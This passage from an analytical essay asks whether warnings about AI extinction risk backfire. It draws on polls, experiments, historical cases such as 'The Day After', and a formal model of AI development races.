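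The attack on Altman does not seem to have made Americans unwilling to listen to warnings about AI risk. Five months later, Coxon's post reached a far larger audience than earlier resignations had. Campaigners may still have lost some trust because of the attack.

### "Doomers" and organised opposition

After the attack, supporters of the industry in Silicon Valley and the White House quickly blamed "doomers". NonZero Newsletter reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The newsletter put some of the blame on Silicon Valley's self-serving libertarianism. Altman was more conciliatory, writing that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" while asking people to calm their rhetoric and tactics (Fortune, 2026).

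The word "doomer" is useful to opponents because it covers so many people. Dietterich used it in survey questions to describe a perspective, Krishnan's allies used it for critics of the industry, and Fortune used it for a man accused of attempted murder. Voters who hear the same word for all of them may stop distinguishing between them, and Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to lose support in this way.

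The label could also become associated with one political party. If Republicans came to see fear of AI as something only Democrats feel, or the reverse, each new warning might alienate one party's supporters. That had not happened by September 2026, when Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both responded to Coxon's post with alarm. Campaigners have good reason to keep prominent supporters in both parties.

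The best-funded opposition comes from Leading the Future, a network of political committees that tries to influence elections. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill to make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

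The choice of target suggests that the backers cared more about legislation than rhetoric. Bores's bill would have imposed duties on AI companies regardless of public views on extinction, though he was not asking for a ban. Industries also resist rules that have nothing to do with extinction. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but legislators postponed it after technology companies objected strongly. Biotechnology companies also lobbied hard over genetically modified crops. So proposed AI laws would probably have met organised opposition even if nobody had warned of a catastrophe.

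The warnings still played some part in the opposition. Bills like the RAISE Act exist partly because legislators worry about catastrophic risks, and alarming language may have helped opponents raise money. But the campaigns would have backfired here only if the opposition left AI rules weaker than they would have been without any warnings, not merely because a bill that campaigners wanted drew opposition. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softened version of the RAISE Act, which gave its supporters less than they had asked for but more regulation than the state had before.

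## Do warnings make people feel that nothing can be done?

Warnings about a catastrophe can leave people feeling less able to prevent it, but there is little evidence that this stops them from acting. In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, but very few treated it as a priority. More pressing worries explain these polls better than fatalism, the belief that nothing people do can change the outcome.

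### Three neighbours who do nothing

Suppose three neighbours read the same leaflet about AI risk. All three believe it, but none writes to their representative. The first thinks companies will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. The second thinks public pressure could stop them, but that one more letter would make no difference. The third thinks a letter might well help, but has a sick parent and a rent increase to deal with.

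Only the first neighbour is a fatalist. The second doubts that their own contribution would matter, and the third cares more about other things. A more frightening leaflet might get the third neighbour to write, but it wouldn't help the second and could make the first even more resigned.

These questions would tell them apart:

| State | Question | Answer that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | "If governments and the public tried hard to prevent an AI catastrophe, how much would that reduce the risk?" | "Not at all" |
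| Low participative efficacy | "If many people were already pressing the government to limit AI, how much difference would it make if you joined them?" | "None", from someone who thinks a joint effort would reduce the risk |
| Low salience | "Which two issues matter most to you when you decide how to vote?" | Any two issues other than AI |

The first question should go only to people who think a catastrophe is possible, because anyone who finds the idea absurd will also answer "not at all". The question about voting has to come before any mention of AI, because someone who has just spent ten minutes answering questions about extinction is more likely to call AI a top issue.

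Pollsters have rarely asked people whether they feel that nothing can be done about AI. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. The vast majority covered what people think about AI, and few covered what they feel or do. Dreksler and colleagues also say that researchers make too little use of validated measures, which are questions tested to see whether they measure what they are supposed to.

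### Worried, but not about AI first

Four recent American polls asked about the danger AI poses to humanity: Yahoo/YouGov (2025), The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a Politico poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

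| Poll | Date | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 adults | October 2025 | It is very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | May and June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, 2,064 adults | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
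| Quinnipiac University, adults | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The figures do not form a trend, because each pollster asked a different question. People more readily agree that there is a moderate risk of something than that it is likely, and they are readier still to say they are concerned that it could happen.

Some of these opinions are also loosely held. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, but 63% thought it would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% therefore gave both answers, which are hard to reconcile. People who form their opinion about extinction while answering a poll are unlikely to write to a politician about it, so their inaction need not be a sign of fatalism.

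The Argument also found that only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These estimates come from rounded percentages and could be off by a few points. Even so, expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to voters' priorities.

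The claim in the poll's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because someone with ten serious worries can still list only two. Many of the competing worries are more immediate. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries, and 60% felt more anxious about money than a year earlier.

Most people also want action on AI safety. Quinnipiac University found that 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured continuing. This is only mild evidence against widespread fatalism, because a fatalist can support a pause in a poll while expecting it never to happen.

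### Pessimism that isn't fatalism

In the Politico poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. Their answer shows how large they think the danger is, but not whether they think anyone can prevent it, so it doesn't establish that they are "quite fatalistic", as Landymore (2026) describes them in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Yudkowsky and Soares are about as certain as anyone that superintelligence would kill everybody, yet they campaign against it because they think governments can still stop companies from building it.

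The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligence if companies built it, and 58% opposed building it. Despair about controlling superintelligence is a good reason to support a ban, but it would be a problem for a campaign asking the public to fund research on controlling it.

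Distrust of government is closer to the feeling that action is useless. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that most people hold this doubt across age groups and education levels. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. Someone who expects nothing from politicians has less reason to write to one, though they might conclude that politicians need more pressure.

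Warnings about AI probably did not create much of this distrust. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, taken during a government shutdown, 64% had an unfavourable opinion of Congress.

### Why a gap between worry and action proves so little

The gap can be misleading. In a hypothetical experiment, a campaign sends a warning to 1,000 randomly chosen people and nothing to another 1,000.

| | No warning | Warning |
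|---|---|---|
| People who worry about AI | 300 | 600 |
| Worried people who write to their representative | 30 | 50 |
| Worried people who do nothing | 270 | 550 |
| Share of worried people who write | 10% | 8% |

The warning produced 20 extra letters, even though a smaller share of worried people wrote one. The share fell because the warning reached people who had never thought about AI before, and the newly worried are usually less committed than those who worried already. Someone who saw only the 550 worried people doing nothing in the second column might wrongly conclude that the warning had paralysed them.

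The warning could still have made some people fatalistic. For example, ten people who would have written might have given up, while thirty others wrote for the first time. To find out, the campaign would have to ask both the people it warned and those it didn't whether they think a joint effort could reduce the risk. The national polls can't be used to test this because they have no group that went without warnings.

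### Expecting superintelligence and opposing it

People who think a technology is coming may see no point in resisting it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 about "superhuman AI", its term for superintelligence. 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, while 23% thought technical limits or the government would prevent it.

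Just under two-thirds nevertheless supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. At least roughly three in ten adults must therefore expect superhuman AI and also want to halt the work that leads to it.

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about AI's current abilities. Among high scorers, 77% expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to support stronger regulation. If expecting superhuman AI made people give up, we would see less support for regulation among high scorers, although knowing more about AI could independently cause both views.

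There are two reasons to be cautious about the survey. First, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published it, and participants rated lists of benefits and risks before giving their views on policy. Second, the survey summary refers to "perceived inevitability", but participants only predicted that someone would develop the technology. A person can predict that a friend will keep smoking and still think the friend could quit. A better question would include the answer "companies will build it whatever governments do".

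Americans' emotions about AI don't suggest resignation either. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that half were worried about it, and that the share who were angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Anger usually means people think somebody should have behaved differently, although they can also be angry about things they can't change.

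Fatalism may be a bigger problem among people who work on AI than among the public. Coxon's former colleagues, who treated the AI race as inevitable and kept quiet, have far more influence over it than the average voter.

### More sharing, fewer trees

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) is relevant to this argument because it measured effort as well as opinion. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises or messages that experts had proposed, or to a control group that read a passage from a literary text. One of the 11 aimed to make people feel negative emotions about climate change.

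The researchers then measured four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. Participants could complete up to eight pages of picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page.

The negative message raised people's willingness to share information by 12.1%, the most of the 11 tested. The researchers put a 94% chance on the true figure being between 9.8% and 14.6%. But people who saw the message appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group. One explanation, based on Witte's efficacy theory, is that the message frightened people without convincing them that planting a few trees would help.

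But three other exercises that were not especially gloomy also appeared to reduce tree planting. One asked people to write a letter to a member of a future generation, one invited them to join in a common effort, and one made climate change feel closer to home. Of the 11 exercises, the letter raised support for climate policies the most (by 2.6 points out of 100), and making climate change feel closer raised belief in it the most (by 2.3 points).

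These four exercises took the longest to complete, and people who had spent more time on the survey may just have wanted to finish it. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, some negative effects on tree planting remained, while five of the other exercises seemed to increase it. Impatience can explain much of the result without any appeal to fatalism, though the analysis was exploratory and doesn't rule out that negative emotion discouraged people.

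None of the 11 exercises, including the negative one, detectably reduced support for climate policies. This result is more relevant to AI campaigns, which are mostly meant to win political support.

### A film about nuclear war

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast "The Day After", a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath. Over 80 million Americans watched it (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986, *Before and after the day after*). It is probably the closest historical parallel to a mass-market film about AI extinction, and psychologists at the time worried that it would make people feel that nothing could be done.

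Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, predicted that a film about nuclear war would make viewers less intent on preventing one, because it would frighten them without giving them a clear way to remove the threat. Sixty-three students filled in questionnaires before and after the film, and those who watched it generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards. This change in attitude doesn't show whether they became less intent on acting to prevent a war.

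Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, came closer to testing it. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, gave themselves a lower chance of surviving one, and had less desire to survive it. Their emotions about nuclear war had become more passive, and the researchers called the overall reaction "depressive in nature".

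Yet people were also more likely to say they intended to take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. The loss of efficacy that Steyaert's argument depends on did occur, but intentions rose anyway. Perhaps people who felt less powerful also felt that the problem was more urgent, and the urgency mattered more. Americans in 1983 could also join a large existing movement for a nuclear freeze, so they didn't have to work out what to do.

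The study has no true control group, and many of the changes appeared both in people who had watched the film and in people who hadn't. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity and controversy around the broadcast, but other news could have contributed, such as the Soviet Union walking out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the film. People also find it much easier to intend to act than to follow through.

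A second team found almost no effect. Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports nationwide telephone interviews on the evening of the broadcast, 510 before the film and 418 after it. Views on a nuclear freeze, disarmament and the likelihood of war barely changed, and the researchers found no marked change in people's sense of political efficacy. The only significant change was that the share of people who declined to say whether Ronald Reagan or his rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%, which the researchers interpreted as good news for Reagan.

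The two studies could both be right. If the controversy before the broadcast caused much of the change in attitudes, it had already affected the 510 people whom Adams's team interviewed that evening, so comparing them with later interviewees would not detect that change. With samples of that size, the team could also have missed a change of up to about six percentage points. The film itself may have had little immediate effect, while weeks of national argument about nuclear war made people both gloomier and more willing to act.

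### Giving worried people something to do

Campaigners accused of spreading despair reply that worried people will act if asked to do something specific. In November 2026, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems, published *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026). It lists seven ways to help, and the first three are to tell friends and colleagues about one's concerns, to post about them on social media, and to write to, call or visit elected representatives. Wiblin tells readers to pick one and start that week.

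Although the title addresses people who feel powerless, Wiblin thinks the main obstacle is that the issue isn't yet extremely important to the public. He argues that large majorities already want companies to develop AI more carefully. He tells the fatalistic neighbour that a determined American government could stop the pursuit of superintelligence, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, made with parts from a handful of factories and housed at known locations. He tells the neighbour who doubts that one letter matters that each individual has a modest effect, but the public as a whole may have more influence than the AI companies.

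This is sensible advice under Witte's theory, but Wiblin doesn't offer a test of whether the list gets people to act. The climate experiment suggests that people will agree to some requests more readily than others. Talking and posting resemble sharing climate information, which the negative message increased. Visiting a politician takes effort, as the tree-planting task did.

Political action in 2026 partly supports the campaigners. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians roughly one email for every five people on its mailing list, so many worried people will evidently act on an easy request. But these subscribers had all chosen to join a list about AI risk, and nobody knows how many would have written without being asked.

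Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters in a poll agreed with a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The bill shows that warnings had not frightened politicians into silence. But voters who agree with a bill in a poll haven't taken political action, and it's unclear from the bill's announcement how many citizens had pressed for it.

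Harder requests have done worse. By May 2026 the march in Washington had only about 1% of the pledges it needed. Fatalism could explain this, since some visitors to the website may have thought a march was hopeless. But others may have been unwilling to give up a weekend, and most Americans had probably never heard of the march. The organisers could distinguish fatalism from obscurity by asking people who leave the page without signing why they didn't sign.

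## Do warnings increase public support for an AI race?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether an extinction warning makes people want their own country to build powerful AI first. In the closest experiment, from 2018, warnings about an arms race either slightly reduced Americans' support for military AI or left it unchanged. But support for AI weapons rises when people hear that another country is building them. Campaigners are therefore probably more likely to encourage racing by talking about rivals than by talking about danger.

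### Believing half of a warning

Warnings could increase support for an AI race among people who believe only part of them. Suppose a campaign says that superintelligence would be the most powerful technology in history and would kill everyone. Someone who believes both claims has no reason to want their country to build it first, because the winner would die too, but someone who believes only the claim about power may conclude that China must not have it first.

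This response depends on three beliefs: that AI will be immensely powerful, that whoever builds it can control it, and that a rival will build it if we don't. MIRI's campaign asserts the first and denies the second. It could still backfire if people accept that AI will be powerful more readily than they accept that it can't be controlled. This is plausible because people can see what AI does, while the claim about control takes some argument. However, most voters in Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey already doubted that humans would control superintelligence. Americans often hear the third belief from politicians who oppose strict AI rules.

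### Three articles about an arms race

The researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested related messages on 2,000 Americans in an experiment described in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that the United States and China were beginning an "AI arms race" and investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A randomly chosen quarter, the control group, read nothing else. The rest each read one of three short articles, which the Center's *Appendix B* reproduces.

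One article argued that the government should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. Another warned that the two countries might deploy military AI they could not control, which could lead to rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk's view that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The last article gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead. He said that AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization", but also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

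Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this means giving up some American advantages.

| What participants read | Agreed with investment | Disagreed with investment | Average for investment | Average for cooperation |
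|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 49% | 14% | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 17% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Risk of war, quoting Musk | 46% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Risk of war, quoting Hawking | 50% | 13% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

As in the full report by the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), these averages count each "I don't know" answer as the overall average.

Zhang and Dafoe report that the article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure is the relative fall in the average answer, not the share of readers who changed their minds. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average fell by about 0.17 points, from 0.61 to 0.45 after rounding. The percentage means little, because zero is only a label for the middle answer. If the researchers had numbered the answers from 1 to 5, the same change would have been a fall of about 5%, from 3.61 to 3.45. The share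 of readers who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. The effect size (d) is only about 0.15.

None of the other changes was statistically significant. The researchers tested six effects (those of three articles on responses to two statements), and chance alone would produce at least one as large as this about one time in ten. So the experiment is only modest evidence that warning people about an arms race makes them less supportive of one.

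Of the three articles, the Hawking article is the closest to an AI risk campaign, since it discusses both a possible catastrophe for civilisation and a rival country. Its readers supported military investment about as much as the control group did. Even the article that openly called for racing did not increase support for racing.

However, the control group had also read about the arms race. If that introduction made people keener to invest, it would have done so in all four groups, so comparing them would not reveal the effect. The experiment also took place years before ChatGPT, and its articles were about war between countries, not superintelligence escaping human control.

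Participants did not treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so someone's view of one barely predicted their view of the other. The Center for the Governance of AI's report says that 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured investment, but this looks too low. About half of all participants favoured investment, so with such a weak correlation, nearly half of those who favoured cooperation should have too. The Center's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.12 among people who read the Musk article, so slightly more of them may have seen a conflict between the two policies.

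A campaign could therefore win support for a treaty without reducing support for racing. Its organizers would need to survey people about both to find out.

### When another country builds it first

In a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults, 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked about a situation in which other countries developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%, according to Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Strong support roughly doubled to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

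An experiment with 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?*, supports this. People became more supportive of developing lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals, or allies, were already doing so. Allies' weapons are not much of a threat, so fear may not be the whole explanation. Perhaps people find a weapon more acceptable once friendly countries are building it, much as anti-drug adverts may have made marijuana seem normal.

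The result also fits older research by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. He wrote in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that public support for autonomous weapons rises when they seem more necessary.

Worry about rivals does not always lead people to support matching them. In a survey for ITIF (2026), 53% of adults were very concerned about other nations using military AI against the United States, but only 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons.

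A drone that chooses its own targets is also very different from superintelligence, and people may see less point in matching a rival whose technology would kill its makers. Still, these results are a reason for campaigners to be careful about saying that China is a year away from superintelligence. That claim makes the danger sound urgent, but it also gives listeners the main reason to race.

### Do people who fear AI want more military AI?

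*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. It asked how strongly they associated AI with four risks: unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity. It also asked how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

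The researchers predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would be less supportive of its military use, but they found the opposite. For each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale, support was 0.10 points higher, after adjusting for perceived benefits, attitudes to military force and several other factors. The equivalent figure for perceived benefits was 0.45.

Jungherr and colleagues offer a security dilemma as one explanation. People who think AI is dangerous may also assume that other countries will use it, and conclude that their own military needs it too. If so, warnings could increase support for racing even among people who fully believe them.

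But the result has other possible explanations. People who rate the risks of AI highly may think that AI matters a lot, in both good and bad ways. Some people also give high ratings to almost any statement. That habit would help explain why people with more confidence in international rules also tended to support military AI more, again contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey can't separate these explanations. Their survey also measured approval of particular uses of AI, and someone can approve of AI that recommends evacuation routes without wanting to beat China to superintelligence.

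### How the question changes the majority

Most Americans say they want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people that spring, in which 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. People who said they were more familiar with AI applications, such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, gave higher ratings, even after adjusting for sex, education and age.

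Awareness of AI does not necessarily make people want to race. People who like technology are more likely to try ChatGPT and may also be more likely to want their country to excel at technology. Familiarity with AI products is also different from exposure to warnings, since someone can use a chatbot every day without hearing that AI might cause human extinction. If knowing about AI made people afraid of losing a race, people who knew more should be more worried about China leading, but RAND found no such link. RAND suggests that people familiar with AI value American leadership because they see an opportunity.

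Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI. The gap between this figure and RAND's 72% is poor evidence that opinion changed, because another 34% of Pew's respondents called it somewhat important, and many of them might have chosen a 6 or 7 on RAND's scale.

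Neither question mentioned the possible downsides of leading in AI. Majority support for leading tends to disappear when pollsters ask people to weigh it against safety. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if this might give China the lead. Yet most voters in an earlier survey by the same firm, Change Research, supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. Swartz gives no exact percentages for either result.

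Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, limited regulation or strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead. A plurality chose limited regulation. TIME reports that in 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants more caution in AI development, asked voters to choose between using America's lead to stop any country from building powerful AI and building it as fast as possible to outpace China.

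| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | How important is American leadership in AI? | 72% gave it at least 6 out of 10 |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | How important is American leadership in AI? | 43% said extremely or very important |
| Swartz, 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | Most chose stricter rules |
| Napolitan News Service, 2026 | Which is the bigger risk? | 43% said limited regulation, 33% strict regulation |
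| TIME, 2024 | Stop any country from building powerful AI, or outpace China? | 50% would stop everyone, 23% would race |

Depending on the question, polls of the same public can find a large majority for leading in AI or for putting safety first, even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 30 want their country to lead in AI above all, 40 want it to lead but care more about safety, and 30 care only about safety. Seventy would say that leadership is important, but 70 would also choose safety if they had to pick between the two.

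Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that more people supported limits on AI and protection for copyright than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The survey was by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers. It represents people whose work AI threatens, so it has a stake in the result. Even if the result is accurate, the popularity of two separate ideas doesn't show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

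Most of these questions also leave out an agreement that would bind both countries. In Engagious' focus groups, conservatives worried more than liberals about China obtaining AI chips and using them against the United States. But most of the conservative men who doubted that China would restrain itself supported such an agreement. A poll that offered them only American rules or American leadership could have wrongly counted them as supporters of a race.

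### Imagining a crisis with China

A few very small experiments have asked people to imagine a confrontation over AI. In a pilot with 42 people recruited from an online community interested in AI risk, about half first read that China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon be given control of China's military. This group had to decide, as president, whether to order an immediate strike. All participants then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries over the next century.

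Those who read the scenario rated cooperation five to nine percentage points more likely than the control group did. For example, they put the chance of a lasting joint pause at 19%, compared with 13% in the control group. This hints that a frightening story about a rival might make cooperation seem more likely, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Participants also estimated how likely cooperation was without saying whether they wanted it. And 38% of those who read the scenario authorised the strike.

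*Mikko's Shortform* reports a similar experiment with about 40 Americans. This time the scenario had no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation, but a sample that small could have missed any effect that wasn't very large. Nine in ten conservatives authorised the strike, compared with two in ten liberals, though both groups supported cooperation about equally.

These percentages are too unreliable to generalise from, but the willingness to strike deserves a larger study. Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to race, but may want to attack a country that won't stop developing it. For a campaign that wants a peaceful treaty, that could be a worse result than having its warnings dismissed.

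### The missing experiment

The main experiments with extinction warnings did not measure support for an AI race, and neither did Kestin and Soares at Harvard. The studies of rivalry used messages about war and weapons.

The missing experiment would randomly assign people to read an extinction warning, a statement that China is close behind, both, or neither. Researchers would then ask everyone whether the United States should speed up AI development. The table shows invented results.

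| Share who want to speed up | No mention of China | China is close behind |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30% | 45% |
| Extinction warning | 22% | 52% |

In this example, the warning lowers support for racing by eight points among people who read nothing about China, but raises it by seven points among people who also read about China. A researcher who tested the warning alone would call it a success, while one who averaged over all four groups would find almost no effect. But Americans who hear about AI risk will often hear about China too, so the right-hand column would be the better guide to a campaign's actual effect.

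The researchers should also ask participants whether whoever builds superintelligence could control it. If warnings increase support for a race because people believe that superintelligence would be powerful but not that it would be uncontrollable, the increase should appear mainly among those who answer yes. If support rises just as much among those who answer no, explaining more clearly why nobody could control superintelligence would not solve the problem.

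## Have warnings drawn companies and governments into the race?

Fear of AI helped create at least two of the companies now racing to build it, OpenAI and Anthropic. But their founders were worried years before anyone ran a mass campaign about AI risk, mostly because of books, small meetings and private conversations. American officials began talking about a race with China mainly for reasons other than warnings about AI risk. By 2026, warnings were also building support for a slowdown.

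### What else a warning tells people

Anyone who warns that AI could kill everybody also tells listeners that somebody may soon build it and that it will be enormously powerful. If they add that a reckless company is in the lead, a conscientious listener has a reason to start a more careful company.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general problem an "attention hazard". Drawing attention to a potent idea can increase risk even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has too many possible methods to investigate them all, so experts who worry publicly about one method save him much of the search.

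Al-Qaeda is an unusually direct example of warnings drawing a group toward a dangerous technology. In a 1999 memo about chemical and biological weapons, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote that he and his colleagues had become aware of these weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda later tried to produce anthrax, but as far as investigators could tell, it never made a usable weapon.

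Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt is a more famous but less exact example. The letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard drafted, warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. Roosevelt set up a committee, whose modest research eventually grew into the Manhattan Project. Germany never came close to a bomb, and Einstein later regretted signing. But the letter didn't backfire in the usual sense, because it asked the government to support American research. It was more like a founder's case for beating a dangerous rival than a campaigner's call for everyone to stop.

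Bostrom admits that efforts to think about existential risk could do more harm than good, but he expects them to reduce the risk on balance. He also points out that secrecy can attract attention. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, made it a bestseller.

An attention hazard also shrinks once everyone is aware of the subject. Al-Zawahiri apparently learned something from his enemies' warnings, but the head of an AI company in 2026 already knows that AI is powerful.

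### A worried founder's calculation

A founder who fears artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, may still decide to build it. In an example with invented numbers, if the founder stays out, a rival builds AGI with probability 0.8, and disaster then follows with probability 0.3. If the founder joins, the chance that somebody builds AGI rises to 0.9. The founder is first in 30% of the cases where AGI is built, and disaster then follows with probability only 0.1 because the founder is more careful.

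| What happens | Calculation | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The founder stays out | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| The founder joins, and rivals are as careful as before | 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) | 0.216 |
| The founder joins, and competition raises rivals' disaster risk to 0.35 | 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.35) | 0.2475 |
| The founder joins but turns out to have a disaster risk of 0.2 | 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) | 0.243 |

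Joining looks sensible in the second row, but the advantage disappears if competition raises the rivals' disaster risk from 0.30 to about 0.34, or if the founder's own risk is about 0.19 instead of 0.1. Founders are poor judges of both numbers, because they can't know in advance how rivals will respond and most people think they are more careful than their competitors.

The calculation also leaves out the chance that a new competitor will bring AGI forward by several years, which would give safety researchers less time to work. Other worried people can make the same calculation, and if five of them each start a company, each will see the other four as part of the problem.

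### What happens when several teams compete

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects caution when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

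Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Beating an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The loss is *ε*/*n*, because the team wins one race in *n* and each win is now riskier by *ε*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

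Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

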